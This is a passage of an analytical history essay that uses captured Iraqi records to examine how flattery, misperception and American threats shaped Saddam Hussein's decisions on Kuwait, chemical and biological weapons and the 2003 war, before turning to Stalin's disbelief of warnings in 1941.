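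Other arrangements made Saddam's information worse. In the autumn of 1990 he forbade his intelligence agencies to send him analysis of the United States. He said that when they lacked hard facts, they padded their reports with deductions from newspapers he had already read, and that analysis was his own speciality. An agency that passes on only facts does have less room to slant the conclusion, but Saddam knew little about America and made mistakes of his own. He also asked two ministers, Tariq Aziz at foreign affairs and Latif Jasim at information, to watch for signs of war or peace. He first told them that he put the chances at fifty-fifty, and all three then agreed that nobody could say which was coming.

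Saddam's appointments followed the loyalty–competence trade-off. Kevin Woods told a September 2010 forum held by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, that according to senior Iraqi officers, Saddam chose commanders of the Special Republican Guard, the unit that protected him from coups, for their family ties, stupidity and cowardice. These officers may have resented the men promoted over them, and a weak guard commander doesn't by himself distort a ruler's picture of the outside world. Saddam probably did more harm by discouraging senior officers from talking to one another, even about military matters, because they couldn't compare information or correct each other.

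By 2003 Saddam had stopped visiting the troops. Hussein Kamil's defection to Jordan in August 1995 may be part of the reason. Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard general, said that Saddam spent about 90 percent of his time in Baghdad before the defection and about 20 percent afterwards. A ruler who moves around in secret can't easily visit the front and ask soldiers what happened there.

### Who took part in the decision to invade Kuwait

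Iraq owed its Arab neighbours more than $80 billion when its war with Iran ended in 1988. Saudi Arabia forgave or restructured its share, but Kuwait used the debt as leverage in older disputes. Oil prices were also falling as the Gulf states produced more, and Saddam estimated that each dollar off the price of a barrel cost Iraq a billion dollars a year. He called this a kind of war. His troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and overran it within hours.

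Woods found no record of when Saddam decided to invade Kuwait, which is unsurprising because he usually made such decisions in very small groups. The historian Amatzia Baram said at the Washington Institute that Saddam informed his leadership council only four hours before the troops crossed the border. That may be true of the final order, but senior officials had discussed military action at least two weeks earlier. A tape from about mid-July records them debating a letter of complaint that Aziz was about to send to the Arab League. One man, Muhammad, wanted to seize Kuwait's oil wells by surprise before the letter went out, because he feared that Arab armies would otherwise move between the two countries. Taha Ma'ruf, the vice president, objected that the world would see Iraq as the aggressor. Izzat al-Duri, Saddam's deputy on the Revolutionary Command Council, argued that the letter would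 excuse whatever Iraq did next.

These men disagreed with one another in front of Saddam about timing and presentation, so fear hadn't silenced them completely. But in the published excerpt, nobody asks whether the United States would send an army, and the only foreign troops anyone worries about are Arab.

The flattery is much plainer on a tape made a few days after the invasion. Saddam told his ministers that the leadership had decided to merge Kuwait with Iraq and asked what they thought. Every minister Woods quotes approved. The minister of agriculture called it more than a miracle and urged Saddam to keep going "without boundaries". This flattery came too late to have caused the invasion, but it may have made withdrawal harder to discuss.

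### What Saddam expected of the Americans

Saddam publicly expressed a low opinion of American resolve before the crisis. In a speech in Jordan in February 1990, he said that the United States had left Lebanon as soon as some of its Marines were killed and was showing signs of fatigue. In April he told Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, that he hoped the Americans would occupy Iraq so that Iraqis could kill them all. Woods cautions that Saddam was performing for guests and a video camera. Baram thought that Saddam's faith in American aversion to casualties contributed directly to the invasion. But some of Baram's evidence for that confidence comes from just before the fighting began in 1991, when Saddam was already committed and had good reason to convince himself that things would go well.

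Still, on this subject Saddam seems to have been at least as optimistic as the people around him. On 24 February 1991, the coalition began a ground attack that would last a hundred hours. That day, Muhammad started to imagine what would follow if Iraq inflicted 5,000 American casualties, and Saddam interrupted to say five hundred. Another official thought Iraq would win if it lost one man for every American. Saddam said he had told the military four for one, probably meaning that Iraq could lose four men for every American and still win.

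Washington tried to deter Saddam, but not very clearly. Woods and colleagues note that American officials warned Iraq several times in the months before the invasion of Kuwait. But since October 1989 American policy had been to engage with Iraq in the hope of improving its behaviour, while also protecting America's friends in the Gulf. April Glaspie, the American ambassador, met Saddam on 25 July 1990, and critics later accused her of giving him a green light. She replied that he had been too stupid to believe "clear and repeated warnings" that the United States would support its vital interests. That is vaguer than a promise to fight for Kuwait. The editors found no mention of the meeting on the tapes, so the recordings don't show what Saddam made of it. The case is therefore a poor test of whether an explicit threat of war would have stopped him.

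Saddam also doubted that he would be safe if he held back. In November 1979 he told his advisers that the Americans had arranged the fall of the Shah of Iran. In 1986 he learned of the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran, then at war with Iraq. He called American help to Iran a stab in the back. In December 1990 he traced the whole conflict to 1986 and described the seizure of Kuwait as "an attack and a defense both at the same time". Aziz told American interrogators years later that the affair had helped bring about the invasion because it convinced Saddam that Washington was out to get him personally.

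Saddam seems to have believed this, though an aggressor would have reason to say it either way. He said it in private, long before he needed an excuse, and he heard it from his family too. In September 1989 his half-brother Barzan, Iraq's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wrote to him that the United States was the real danger and might hire someone to assassinate him. Glaspie testified that she thought Saddam's belief was genuine.

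Economic trouble also pushed Saddam toward attacking. Two days after the invasion he told the president of Yemen that he could not have accepted the hardship that followed the war with Iran, because accepting it would have meant failure. Around 1993 he compared Iraq's position to that of an army halted at a minefield, where the enemy's artillery will destroy it if it doesn't keep moving. In terms of the rule for when a ruler attacks, he had come to believe that doing nothing carried a high chance of ruin.

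### Reading American warnings in October 1990

Once Iraq held Kuwait, the coalition's task changed from deterrence to compellence, because it now wanted Saddam to give something up. The tape from about late October 1990 shows how he and his ministers interpreted the coalition's threats. Cheney had just announced that the United States would send 100,000 more troops to the Gulf, where it already had 210,000. Aziz thought this was either a bluff or a sign of an imminent attack. He reasoned that President George H. W. Bush might start a war three or four days before the congressional elections of 6 November, because voters rally to a president when fighting begins. If Bush did not attack then, Aziz thought, he would want to avoid sending bodies home at Christmas.

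Taha Yasin Ramadan, another member of the Revolutionary Command Council, doubted a war would help Bush, but he thought Bush himself was on the ballot. Saddam asked whether a president could go to war if the opposing party controlled both houses of Congress, and wondered whether Bush might postpone the elections.

These are mostly honest mistakes by people who knew little about the United States. Aziz wasn't trying to reassure Saddam, since his argument implied that bombs might fall within days. Better-informed advisers could have corrected much of this immediately. More seriously, they treated the troop announcement as a clue to American party politics. Nobody in the published excerpt suggests that Iraq could remove the danger by leaving Kuwait. Saddam did consider withdrawing that autumn, but he planned to leave behind a puppet government to keep control of Kuwait. The air war began on 17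 January 1991.

### How a defeat became a victory

Saddam thought he had won the 1991 Gulf War. Woods and Stout (2010), in *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions*, trace his conduct in 2003 to the lessons he drew from that war. He identified Iraq with himself, so he took his hold on power as proof that Iraq had survived an attack by thirty-three countries and had therefore won. When Bush lost the 1992 presidential election, Saddam took some of the credit, telling party members, "Bush fell and Iraq lasted!"

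At first Saddam's officers reported fairly honestly. A defence ministry study in 1991 found that the coalition's air power had been far stronger than Iraq's defences and that Iraqi pilots had often been afraid to fly. Even this study claimed that Iraq had shot down between 44 and 150 aircraft, when the coalition initially counted 38 planes lost to enemy action. Later studies were more favourable to Iraq. In 2001 military intelligence listed the Israeli defence ministry and the Dimona nuclear reactor among the targets that Iraqi missiles had hit effectively. Only ten of the missiles fired at Israel exploded in built-up areas, and they killed two people directly.

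Saddam drove this change himself. At a conference in November 1995, officers were using a Pentagon report to assess American air power, and he demanded to know where Iraq's own numbers were. He worked out that the American figures implied about 100,000 hits from one type of helicopter missile, and asked whether the front had really taken that many. It is reasonable to check an enemy's claims against one's own losses, but Saddam was also asking for propaganda from the people he relied on for information. He told the officers that publishing a high accuracy rate for the enemy would harm Iraqi soldiers psychologically, and ordered them to correct the study.

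A month later Hamdani told another conference that the gap between Iraqi and American forces was widening. He proposed replacing Iraq's heavy divisions, which American aircraft could find and destroy, with light infantry trained for guerrilla war. Saddam accused him of being a hostage to American thinking and said that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead. By Hamdani's account, the other speakers then rewrote their talks. The air force had been about to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 because it lacked parts and training. Instead it reported that its strength would grow. Hamdani says lying about military matters became a general habit in the following year or two.

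He was speaking to American interviewers after a defeat, and Iraqi generals had good reason to blame their dead or captured leader. But the record of the November conference supports his account of how Saddam handled unwelcome analysis. Earlier, in October 1994, Saddam's son Qusay told Republican Guard commanders that Iraq would invade Kuwait again. Some of them cautiously warned that they could not defeat the Americans. Saddam replied that they were thinking about numbers when this was a spiritual battle. He reportedly considered jailing the chief doubter but instead advised him to read less. Iraq did not invade, and Saddam may never have meant to. On a tape from the same month, he says he had moved the troops south in the hope of creating a crisis.

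### What he expected in 2003

In December 2002 Hamdani and some fellow officers decided to tell Saddam how unready the army was. Saddam's secretary met them first and told them to make the president happy, and they did. Officers knew of colleagues who had been executed, and everyone had heard that a health minister's dismembered body was delivered to his wife after he gave Saddam an honest opinion.

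Woods and Stout reconstruct Saddam's expectations as a series of fallback positions. He expected the United Nations to stop the Americans from attacking. If it failed, he thought their fear of casualties would limit them to air strikes, which Iraq had survived in 1991 and again during four days of bombing in 1998. If they did send ground troops, he expected Iraqi fighting spirit to hold them far from Baghdad. At worst, he thought, they would occupy the south and he would still be in power at the end.

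Saddam's preparations suggest that he meant it. He ranked an uprising or coup as the greatest danger, then Iran and Israel, and the United States and Britain last. The largest part of the army faced Iran. He forbade commanders to blow up the bridges on the road to Baghdad without his permission, because broken bridges had slowed his troops on their way to crush the 1991 uprisings. One corps commander was threatened with execution if he destroyed a bridge that American soldiers were already reaching. The air force buried its planes in the sand to save them for after the war.

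Saddam had some reason to rank rebellion above invasion as a threat. By his own count, the government lost control of seventeen of Iraq's eighteen provinces in 1991, so rebels had come closer to ending his rule than the coalition had. His mistake was to assume that the Americans would again stop short of overthrowing him. American signals were far clearer than in 1990, since Washington had been talking openly about pre-emptive war and his removal. But Saddam had heard calls for regime change for years without an invasion, which made each new call easier to ignore.

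### Why he obstructed the inspectors

UN inspectors were supposed to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Saddam obstructed them for years and kept them out from 1998 until November 2002. After the invasion it emerged that Iraq apparently had no such weapons and no active programmes to make them, although the belief that it did was a main American reason for war. There are several explanations for why Saddam took such an enormous risk to protect very little.

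One explanation is that Saddam thought cooperation was pointless. In August 1991 he complained that complying with inspectors only hardened opinion against Iraq. A speaker at the Washington Institute quoted Glaspie's view that Saddam had believed for over twenty years that the United States was irredeemably hostile. But between 1994 and 1998 senior Iraqis repeatedly told the chief inspectors that they wanted talks with Washington, and offered to be America's "best friend in the region bar none". This is some evidence that Saddam wasn't certain of American hostility, though he had little to lose by making the offers. The Americans were reportedly uninterested, which would not have eased his suspicions.

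Saddam may also have seen the inspectors as spies who could help someone kill him. His fear of hidden microphones and his constant movement fit this explanation. This suspicion would have given him a reason to keep the inspectors out of his palaces even if he had nothing to hide there.

A third explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his own people to suspect that he still had the weapons. This fits his ranking of threats, because proving that the weapons were gone would have shown the enemies he feared most that Iraq was weak. It is also compatible with the simplest explanation, that he didn't expect an invasion and so saw no need for large concessions to avoid one. Under both explanations, he would concede more as war seemed more likely, and he did readmit the inspectors when American pressure mounted. He would have had less reason to do so if he had thought concessions useless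 in all circumstances.

Bad reporting may have played some part. In May 1995 Hussein Kamil told a meeting of Saddam's most trusted advisers that he would have preferred not to speak openly about the banned programmes, but that people in the room were confused about them. There are too few tapes from the last two years to tell how much each motive mattered. Under the decision rule, Saddam was choosing between defiance and full disclosure. He underestimated the danger of defiance and probably overestimated the danger of disclosure.

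### Flattery, conviction and American signals

Jervis counts an error as innocent if people would drop it once someone pointed it out. This test also helps to separate the aides' errors from Saddam's own. Saddam's mistakes divide roughly as follows.

| What Saddam believed | Main source | Effect on his calculation | Could an honest aide have corrected it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The army in Kuwait had good morale | Frightened aides | Staying looked safer | Probably, if others had backed Hussein Kamil |
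| Iraq's forces were recovering after 1995 | Aides he had rebuked | Defiance looked safer | Perhaps, but he had punished candour |
| Americans could not bear casualties | Saddam, citing Lebanon | Attacking looked safer | Doubtful |
| Iraq had won in 1991 | Saddam, then his aides | Defiance looked safer | No; Hamdani tried |
| Washington would try to topple him anyway | Saddam, reinforced by Iran-Contra | Holding back looked more dangerous | Doubtful |
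| America might not fight for Kuwait | Possibly mixed American signals | Attacking looked safer | Possibly |

Woods and Stout attribute much of this to motivated bias. Alternatively, Saddam may have reasoned normally from experience, expecting the Americans to beat him and leave him in power as they had before. This probably explains part of his confidence, but he also worked hard to avoid contrary evidence. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, had said that his forces could have overrun Iraq practically unopposed but had never intended to. In 1994 Saddam gave Schwarzkopf's memoirs to his senior officers with orders to find the mistakes and rewrite them.

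Saddam's openness to bad news seems to have depended on what it implied. He could accept that soldiers were demoralized, that governors lied and that he had created too many divisions, but not that he had lost in 1991, because his claim to greatness rested on having won. This fits neither the fully rational ruler of the formal models nor McDermott's narcissist, who cannot learn. It is also hard to separate his officers' flattery from his own conviction in the later years, because his belief in his victory made honest officers afraid, and their false reports then gave him evidence for it.

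Saddam believed that the United States was determined to destroy him and that it was too timid to fight. Under the decision rule, both beliefs make attacking more attractive, even though they seem to conflict. In the earlier numerical example, attacking added an expected loss of 25 and the gain was only 10. If a ruler thinks only that his enemy is timid, and puts the chance of ruin if he attacks at 0.20 instead of 0.30, the added expected loss falls to 15. That is still more than the gain, so he refrains. If he thinks only that the enemy is plotting against him anyway, and puts the chance of ruin if he refrains at 0.15 instead of 0.05, the added loss is again 15 and he refrains. If he believes both, it falls to 5 and he attacks.

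An explicit American promise to defend Kuwait in 1990 might have made Saddam think an invasion was more dangerous. But Iraqi officials had already complained several times in 1989 and 1990 that Washington was using its commitments in the Gulf to build a coalition against them. If Saddam had taken the promise as further proof of this plot, it might have deterred him very little.

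## Saddam Hussein's records: why Iraq held back its chemical and biological weapons in 1991

If bad information made dictators impossible to deter, we would expect Saddam to have used chemical or biological weapons in 1991, but he did not. He had misjudged what would follow his seizure of Kuwait, and he had few scruples about using gas. His forces had used it on Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds during the 1980s, and in March 1987 his deputy Izzat al-Duri remarked that nobody ever asked Iraq why. Before the war, an analyst at the Washington Institute expected Iraq to use gas again if it faced defeat, and doubted that threats would stop Saddam if he thought he was fighting for survival.

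Iraq then lost the war without using its chemical or biological weapons. It fired about 40 missiles at Israel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?*, and others at Saudi Arabia. All but one carried conventional warheads. Engineers filled the other with cement, an allusion to Palestinian stone-throwers. Twenty Israelis died, nearly all from heart attacks or from misusing gas masks they had put on in case the missiles carried chemical weapons.

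### What Iraq had ready

Woods and colleagues cite later American findings that Iraq had filled 25 missile warheads with biological agents: 16 with botulinum toxin, five with anthrax and four with aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. Iraq had also filled 157 bombs with the same agents and was trying to turn an old fighter jet into a pilotless sprayer. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) writes in *The Commitment Trap* that it had 50 chemical warheads for missiles as well.

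In about the second week of January 1991, with a UN deadline for leaving Kuwait due on the 15th, Saddam told Hussein Kamil, his weapons chief, that he wanted the chemical and biological weapons ready to fire by that date. (The editors of the tapes had no access to this recording and relied on a transcript in an American report.) Kamil said the chemical weapons were in excellent shape and that warheads were already at the air bases. When Saddam assumed the biological weapons were ready too, Kamil told him that the forces didn't have them. They were in three underground stores far from Baghdad, moving them would take seven days, and he was worried about contamination. So on this subject, Saddam had an aide who corrected him directly.

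Saddam named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the cities of Israel as targets, and said he would sign orders that commanders could follow if he died. He wanted the weapons used "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity". He also spoke of attacking when it looked feasible, so this was not strictly a plan for retaliation. But around 17 January, just before the missile attacks on Israel began, he told his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the attacks would be conventional and that he would use the other warheads "in return for the warheads they use".

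### The meeting in Geneva

Aziz had met the American secretary of state, James Baker, in Geneva on 9 January. In a letter to Saddam dated the same day, President George H. W. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, or terrorism against members of the coalition. He warned that Saddam and his country would pay "a terrible price" for any of these.

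Baker was more specific about the weapons. He told Aziz that if Iraq used them on coalition forces, the United States would eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as freeing Kuwait, and would hold everyone responsible to account. He didn't mention nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the Americans might use them. Sagan notes that Iraq's published minutes closely match Baker's account, so Aziz's side recorded the threat accurately.

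The nuclear threat was a bluff, since Bush had decided at Camp David in December that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, apparently nobody told the Defense Department or the officers planning the war, and American ships and submarines in the area carried hundreds of nuclear weapons. Other officials improvised. The Marine commander in the Gulf promised that the response to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made this up. Vice President Dan Quayle said he couldn't imagine Bush choosing nuclear weapons under any circumstances, then hurriedly added that no option was ever ruled out. Defense secretary Dick Cheney suggested on television that the Israelis might retaliate with unconventional weapons.

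### What Iraqi leaders expected

Iraqi leaders worried about nuclear attack months before Geneva. The political scientist Paul Avey documents this in *Iraq versus the United States*, a chapter based largely on captured records. A draft speech for Saddam from 12 August 1990, ten days after the invasion of Kuwait, discussed an American senator's remark that the United States might answer chemical weapons with small nuclear ones. It listed three reasons why the Americans might hold back: they would lose international standing, they would pollute one of the world's biggest oil regions, and Iraq could hit back at their troops or at Israel. In October al-Duri told colleagues that if the war lasted six or seven months and began to tear American society apart, the United States might bomb two or three Iraqi cities.

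The government prepared for a nuclear attack. In October a committee worked out how to evacuate Baghdad if a 20-kiloton bomb hit it, and in December a large evacuation drill took place in one of the city's suburbs. The commander of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, spread his forces out because he believed the Americans had nuclear-armed Pershing missiles in Saudi Arabia, though the United States had already destroyed most of its Pershings under a treaty with the Soviet Union. By 29 December Saddam's ministers were complaining that civil defence lectures about the bomb were terrifying the public. Saddam agreed and asked the ministers whether they were a bunch of kids.

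On a tape from November, an adviser suggests publicly repeating that Iraq would use chemical weapons if attacked. Al-Duri says it would be dangerous to reveal this, and Aziz says it would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". Avey treats Aziz's remark as a warning against using the weapons, although Aziz was talking about announcing an intention to use them. The remark is still good evidence that Aziz thought using them might bring on a nuclear attack, since he thought even an announcement might. Saddam replies that Iraq would strike with everything it has. He also claims that its new chemicals are 200 times as destructive as those it used on Iran. This was false, as an article in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula points out, but nobody in the published excerpt disputes it.

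### Why the weapons stayed in storage

Iraq's army in Kuwait may have had no chemical weapons to use. GulfLINK's *Factors Deterring Iraqi Use of Chemical Weapons* (1995) reproduces a memo that American intelligence analysts wrote less than two weeks after the ceasefire. They had found no evidence that Iraq ever moved chemical weapons into the Kuwaiti theatre, and thought their absence was the most likely reason Iraq hadn't used them. The Iraqis seem to have expected the coalition to fight as the Iranians had, which would have given them days or weeks to bring the weapons forward. The ground war lasted four days. By then bombing had badly damaged Iraqi communications, destroyed the known production plants and put the air force out of action. If the analysts were right, Saddam's misjudgement of how the coalition would fight helped to prevent a chemical attack.

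However, this can't explain why Iraq didn't fire missiles with chemical warheads. Iraqi crews kept firing missiles at Israeli and Saudi cities after the air war began on 17 January, and Kamil had told Saddam that the chemical warheads were available.

Several people in a position to know said that American threats deterred Iraq from using its chemical and biological weapons. Wafiq al-Samarrai, the head of Iraqi military intelligence, claimed that he and others had told Saddam plainly that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. In 1995 Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that Iraq had held back because of Bush's warning. In 2010 remarks quoted in Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, Baker said that when interrogators asked Saddam why he had held back, he recalled the Geneva message. The Israeli air force commander,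 Avihu Ben-Nun, instead credited fear of Israel. He had hinted at a nuclear response in a television interview, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes.

Sagan doubts the Iraqi statements. By 1995 it suited Saddam to look like the victim of nuclear bullying, and it was less embarrassing to tell his officers that he had saved Iraqis from a nuclear holocaust than that he had been afraid of losing power. Ben-Nun could only guess at what Saddam was thinking. The wartime records are better evidence because nobody made them to explain the outcome, and they show Aziz raising the nuclear danger about two months before he met Baker. Avey concludes that Iraqi leaders did not need an explicit threat to limit themselves. Before the archive was open, Cigar (1992) had similarly suggested in *Chemical Weapons and the Gulf War* that an enemy's mere ability to escalate further may deter a weaker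 state.

Others who have studied the captured records think American and Israeli threats played a minimal role. A discussion in late December about whether to pollute Kuwait's sewers with chemicals supports their view. Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali for his part in gassing the Kurds, argued against the idea without mentioning American retaliation. He told Saddam that the chemicals would disperse, would be hard to clean up and might drift out to sea and harm Iraqis.

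The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarizes a talk in which David Palkki, one of the editors of the tapes, argued for a mixture of causes. Saddam thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons even if he didn't use chemical ones, and he had believed since the late 1970s that they wanted to overthrow him. A threat to do something the ruler already expects should not change his behaviour much. Palkki also rejected technical difficulties as a full explanation, partly because Kamil had said that everything was ready. In the transcript, however, Kamil says this only about the chemicals.

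Palkki argues that a threat weakens when a leader expects a high risk even if he refrains. The decision rule supports this, but the threat stops working only when that risk is nearly as high as the risk from acting. Suppose Saddam saw a 40 percent chance of ruin if he kept the weapons in storage and a 90 percent chance if he used them. He would be very pessimistic about American intentions, but using the weapons would still raise his risk by 50 percentage points. Al-Duri's forecast in October suggests that Iraqi leaders did think this way, since he expected a nuclear attack only if the war went badly for the Americans.

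The remaining explanation is that Saddam was saving the weapons as his own deterrent. On 8 January, the day before the Geneva meeting, the commander of his missile force received instructions to fire chemical and biological warheads when ordered to, or "in the event of a massive strike against Iraq". Saddam told him separately that conventional missiles would come first. After the war, Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that the special warheads were only for retaliating against a nuclear attack on Baghdad. According to the Peninsula's article, Saddam was also willing to use them against an American march on the capital, and he told his interrogators they were for defending Iraq's sovereignty.

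Saddam may not have become as confident in this deterrent as some accounts suggest. According to an opinion piece carried by MTV Lebanon (2013), he later concluded that it had worked, because the Americans stopped fighting once his army had left Kuwait. But Woods and colleagues found no sign on the tapes that he thought fear of his chemical or biological weapons had kept the Americans out of Baghdad. He credited Iraq's tanks, its fighting spirit and a successful strike with a conventional missile.

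Saving the weapons for the worst case and fearing retaliation are hard to separate as explanations, because saving a weapon makes sense only if using it earlier would make things worse. For the missiles, the most likely explanation combines the two, and the Geneva meeting may have mattered less than what Iraqi leaders already believed. By the end of February, practical obstacles were probably enough to stop the army in Kuwait from using the weapons, whatever Saddam wanted.

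### The warnings Iraq ignored

Iraq did two of the three things Bush said he would not tolerate. It ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and its troops set fire to oil fields across Kuwait. Sagan takes this as a reason to doubt that the threats worked at all.

But Baker had promised to remove the regime only if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq used neither, even though the vaguer threat of a terrible price had failed twice. This fits the idea that rulers respond to what they personally stand to lose, but it is weak evidence because the acts differed in other ways. Burning oil had an immediate military use, since Saddam expected the smoke to hide targets from coalition aircraft. He also didn't treat it as a last resort. When an aide asked in January who could order the demolitions, Saddam said that commanders could decide "according to the situation", whereas chemical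 weapons normally needed his personal order.

The oil fires did have consequences for Iraq. By late February Saddam had agreed to withdraw from Kuwait under a Soviet plan, and Bush had to decide whether to give him time. Bush cited reports of burning oil wells as proof that Iraq was not acting in good faith. He demanded that Iraq withdraw within 48 hours, which would have forced it to leave about half its tanks and artillery behind, and the ground attack followed.

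### Calculated ambiguity

Baker called the American policy "calculated ambiguity". The government hinted at nuclear retaliation without promising it, hoping the enemy would fear it while the president remained free to choose. The Clinton administration kept the policy, and many officials pointed to 1991 as proof that it worked.

Sagan thinks the policy of hinting at nuclear retaliation is dangerous even if it deters. Enemies know that a threat can't change a country's weapons or its real interests. They find the threat believable because a president who makes it and then doesn't carry it out looks weak. But the wish to avoid looking weak also gives him a reason to use nuclear weapons when he would otherwise have chosen not to, a problem Sagan calls the commitment trap.

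Nuclear threats can make chemical attacks less likely and still raise the chance of nuclear use. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without such threats an enemy has a 10 percent chance of using chemical weapons, and the United States has a 5 percent chance of replying with nuclear ones. The chance of nuclear use is then half a percent. If threats cut the chance of a chemical attack to 4 percent but raise the chance of a nuclear reply to 50 percent, the chance of nuclear use rises to 2 percent. Whether the threats are worth making depends on how much worse nuclear use would be than a chemical attack. Sagan expected nuclear use to be very bad in the long run, since other countries would then want nuclear weapons of their own.

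Nuclear threats can also raise the risk of an accidental launch, because a ruler who expects a nuclear strike on his capital has reason to let officers fire without him. Saddam told visiting American senators in April 1990 that his air and missile commanders had orders to launch chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and they heard nothing from their superiors. UN inspectors later found evidence consistent with a limited version of these orders. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition store near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it was nuclear. An Iraqi missile officer who had lost contact with Baghdad could have mistaken the blast for a nuclear strike, and Saddam's own fear of ruin would not have stopped that officer from firing. But Saddam described the orders months before the Gulf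 crisis, and they concerned Israel, so the American threats of January 1991 can't have been their original cause.

Sagan proposed instead that the United States promise a devastating conventional response without explicitly threatening to use nuclear weapons. He accepted that this would give up some deterrence. Baker could still have threatened Saddam's regime, which was his clearest threat in Geneva and one the United States could carry out without nuclear weapons.

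### The bomb Saddam wanted

Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, used the captured records to show that in the late 1970s and early 1980s Saddam wanted a bomb largely so that he could fight a long conventional war against Israel. A nuclear-armed Iraq might therefore have been dangerous even if he had been as careful with a nuclear weapon as he was with his chemical and biological weapons in 1991.

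Saddam explained his reasoning to a group of military officials in 1978. When Arab armies advanced, Israel would threaten them with its nuclear weapons. He said of the Arabs, "If they do not have the atom, they will stop." If Iraq had a bomb too, each side would deter the other from using one, and the armies could keep fighting with conventional weapons. Saddam thought the Arabs would win such a war because they had more soldiers and could bear more casualties. In March 1979 he told senior party officials that Iraq should press the Soviet Union for a single nuclear weapon, which would allow a "patient war" for the land Israel had captured in 1967. He also imagined that if the Americans made a nuclear threat during the advance, Iraq would answer, "Yes, thank you, we will stop."

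These thoughts show that nuclear weapons could deter Saddam, which is why getting a bomb of his own might have made him more aggressive. Suppose the ruler in the earlier numerical example, whom the threat deters, is planning a conventional attack and fears nuclear retaliation. If having his own bomb convinces him that the enemy won't dare to use its weapons, he might put the chance of ruin after attacking at 12 percent instead of 30. The added expected loss from attacking then falls from 25 to 7, which is less than the gain of 10, so he attacks. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which smaller wars can look safer when both sides fear the largest one.

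The missile attacks of 1991 were a small-scale version of this plan, with chemical weapons in place of nuclear ones. Saddam predicted that Israel would answer conventional missiles with conventional missiles because it would fear his chemical weapons. But he overestimated his arsenal, and a ruler who does this may take risks because he wrongly believes his weapons will protect him from retaliation. Overestimating the enemy's weapons has the opposite effect and makes a ruler easier to deter.

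Saddam's plan for war with Israel was never very serious as strategy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay notes that he never worked out how to supply an army so far from home, or why Israel would believe that an attack on the Golan Heights would stop there. Israel bombed his main reactor in 1981, so nobody can know what he would have done with a nuclear weapon. But there is some evidence against the 1978 theory that a deterrent would free him to attack Israel. In July 1990 he said that his chemical and biological weapons were already "a sufficient deterrent to confront the Israeli nuclear weapon", yet he invaded Kuwait instead. This suggests that debt, distance and the need for Syrian or Jordanian help held him back from Israel as much as its bomb did.

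### Why this threat got through

Saddam's aides had kept bad news from him about morale and the quality of his tanks, but they spoke more freely about nuclear retaliation. Admitting that soldiers were demoralized implicitly criticized the president's army, while warning that the Americans might use an atomic bomb only fit Saddam's existing belief that his enemy was ruthless. The aides also had reason to speak up because a nuclear strike would have hit them too. And the Americans delivered the threat to the regime themselves, in words simple enough that Saddam didn't need an adviser to interpret them.

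Saddam also feared a nuclear response, which Bush had privately ruled out. In October 1990 the Los Angeles Times reported, citing American military officials, that the United States had no plans to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. If Saddam had been better informed, he might have believed this and had one less reason for restraint. Jervis calls restraint based on such a mistaken fear self-deterrence, and governments can't count on it. Bush and Baker have since described the bluff in their memoirs, so later dictators can learn of it.

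The threat to end Saddam's rule was real, but it could restrain him only while he thought holding back might save him. By 24 February, the first day of the ground war, he was losing that hope. His vice president told him the Americans meant to occupy Iraq and remove the regime, and in another meeting that day Saddam said they wanted to destroy Iraq entirely. Bush stopped the war after a hundred hours, with Saddam still in power, but if the coalition had gone on to Baghdad, Saddam would have had very little left to lose by using the weapons he had saved.

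## Soviet archives: Stalin, Khrushchev and the war scare of 1983

Saddam's records cover one ruler whose control of his government hardly changed. The Soviet Union had Stalin, whom nobody could check, and later leaders whose colleagues could remove them, as they did Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Enough Soviet records are now available to compare how these men judged the risk of war. The best-documented cases are Stalin's disbelief that Germany would attack in 1941, his blockade of Berlin in 1948–49, Khrushchev's deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962, and the KGB's search for signs of an American nuclear attack in the early 1980s.

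### Stalin in 1941

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941 and surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers near the border. Stalin's mistake was failing to foresee an attack on his own country, and nobody had been trying to deter him. The case is still useful because it shows what happened to accurate warnings under a ruler who had recently purged his own intelligence services.

The CIA historian Donald Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings to Stalin in 1940 and 1941 that Germany would attack. Many didn't depend on spies. Close to four million enemy soldiers were gathering along the frontier, and German planes flew hundreds of reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory. The police tracked these flights, and a Russian catalogue of documents, the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, lists their record of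 foreign aircraft that crossed the border between 10 and 19 June 1941.

On 16 June the Berlin station reported that Hitler had decided to attack on the 22nd. The next day Stalin summoned Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, and Fitin's superior, Vsevolod Merkulov. Fitin described the meeting in memoirs he wrote in 1970, later published in English as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Fitin, 2015). Stalin did not offer them a seat. He asked what kind of man the source was, and Fitin said he was an anti-fascist German in the Air Ministry and there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

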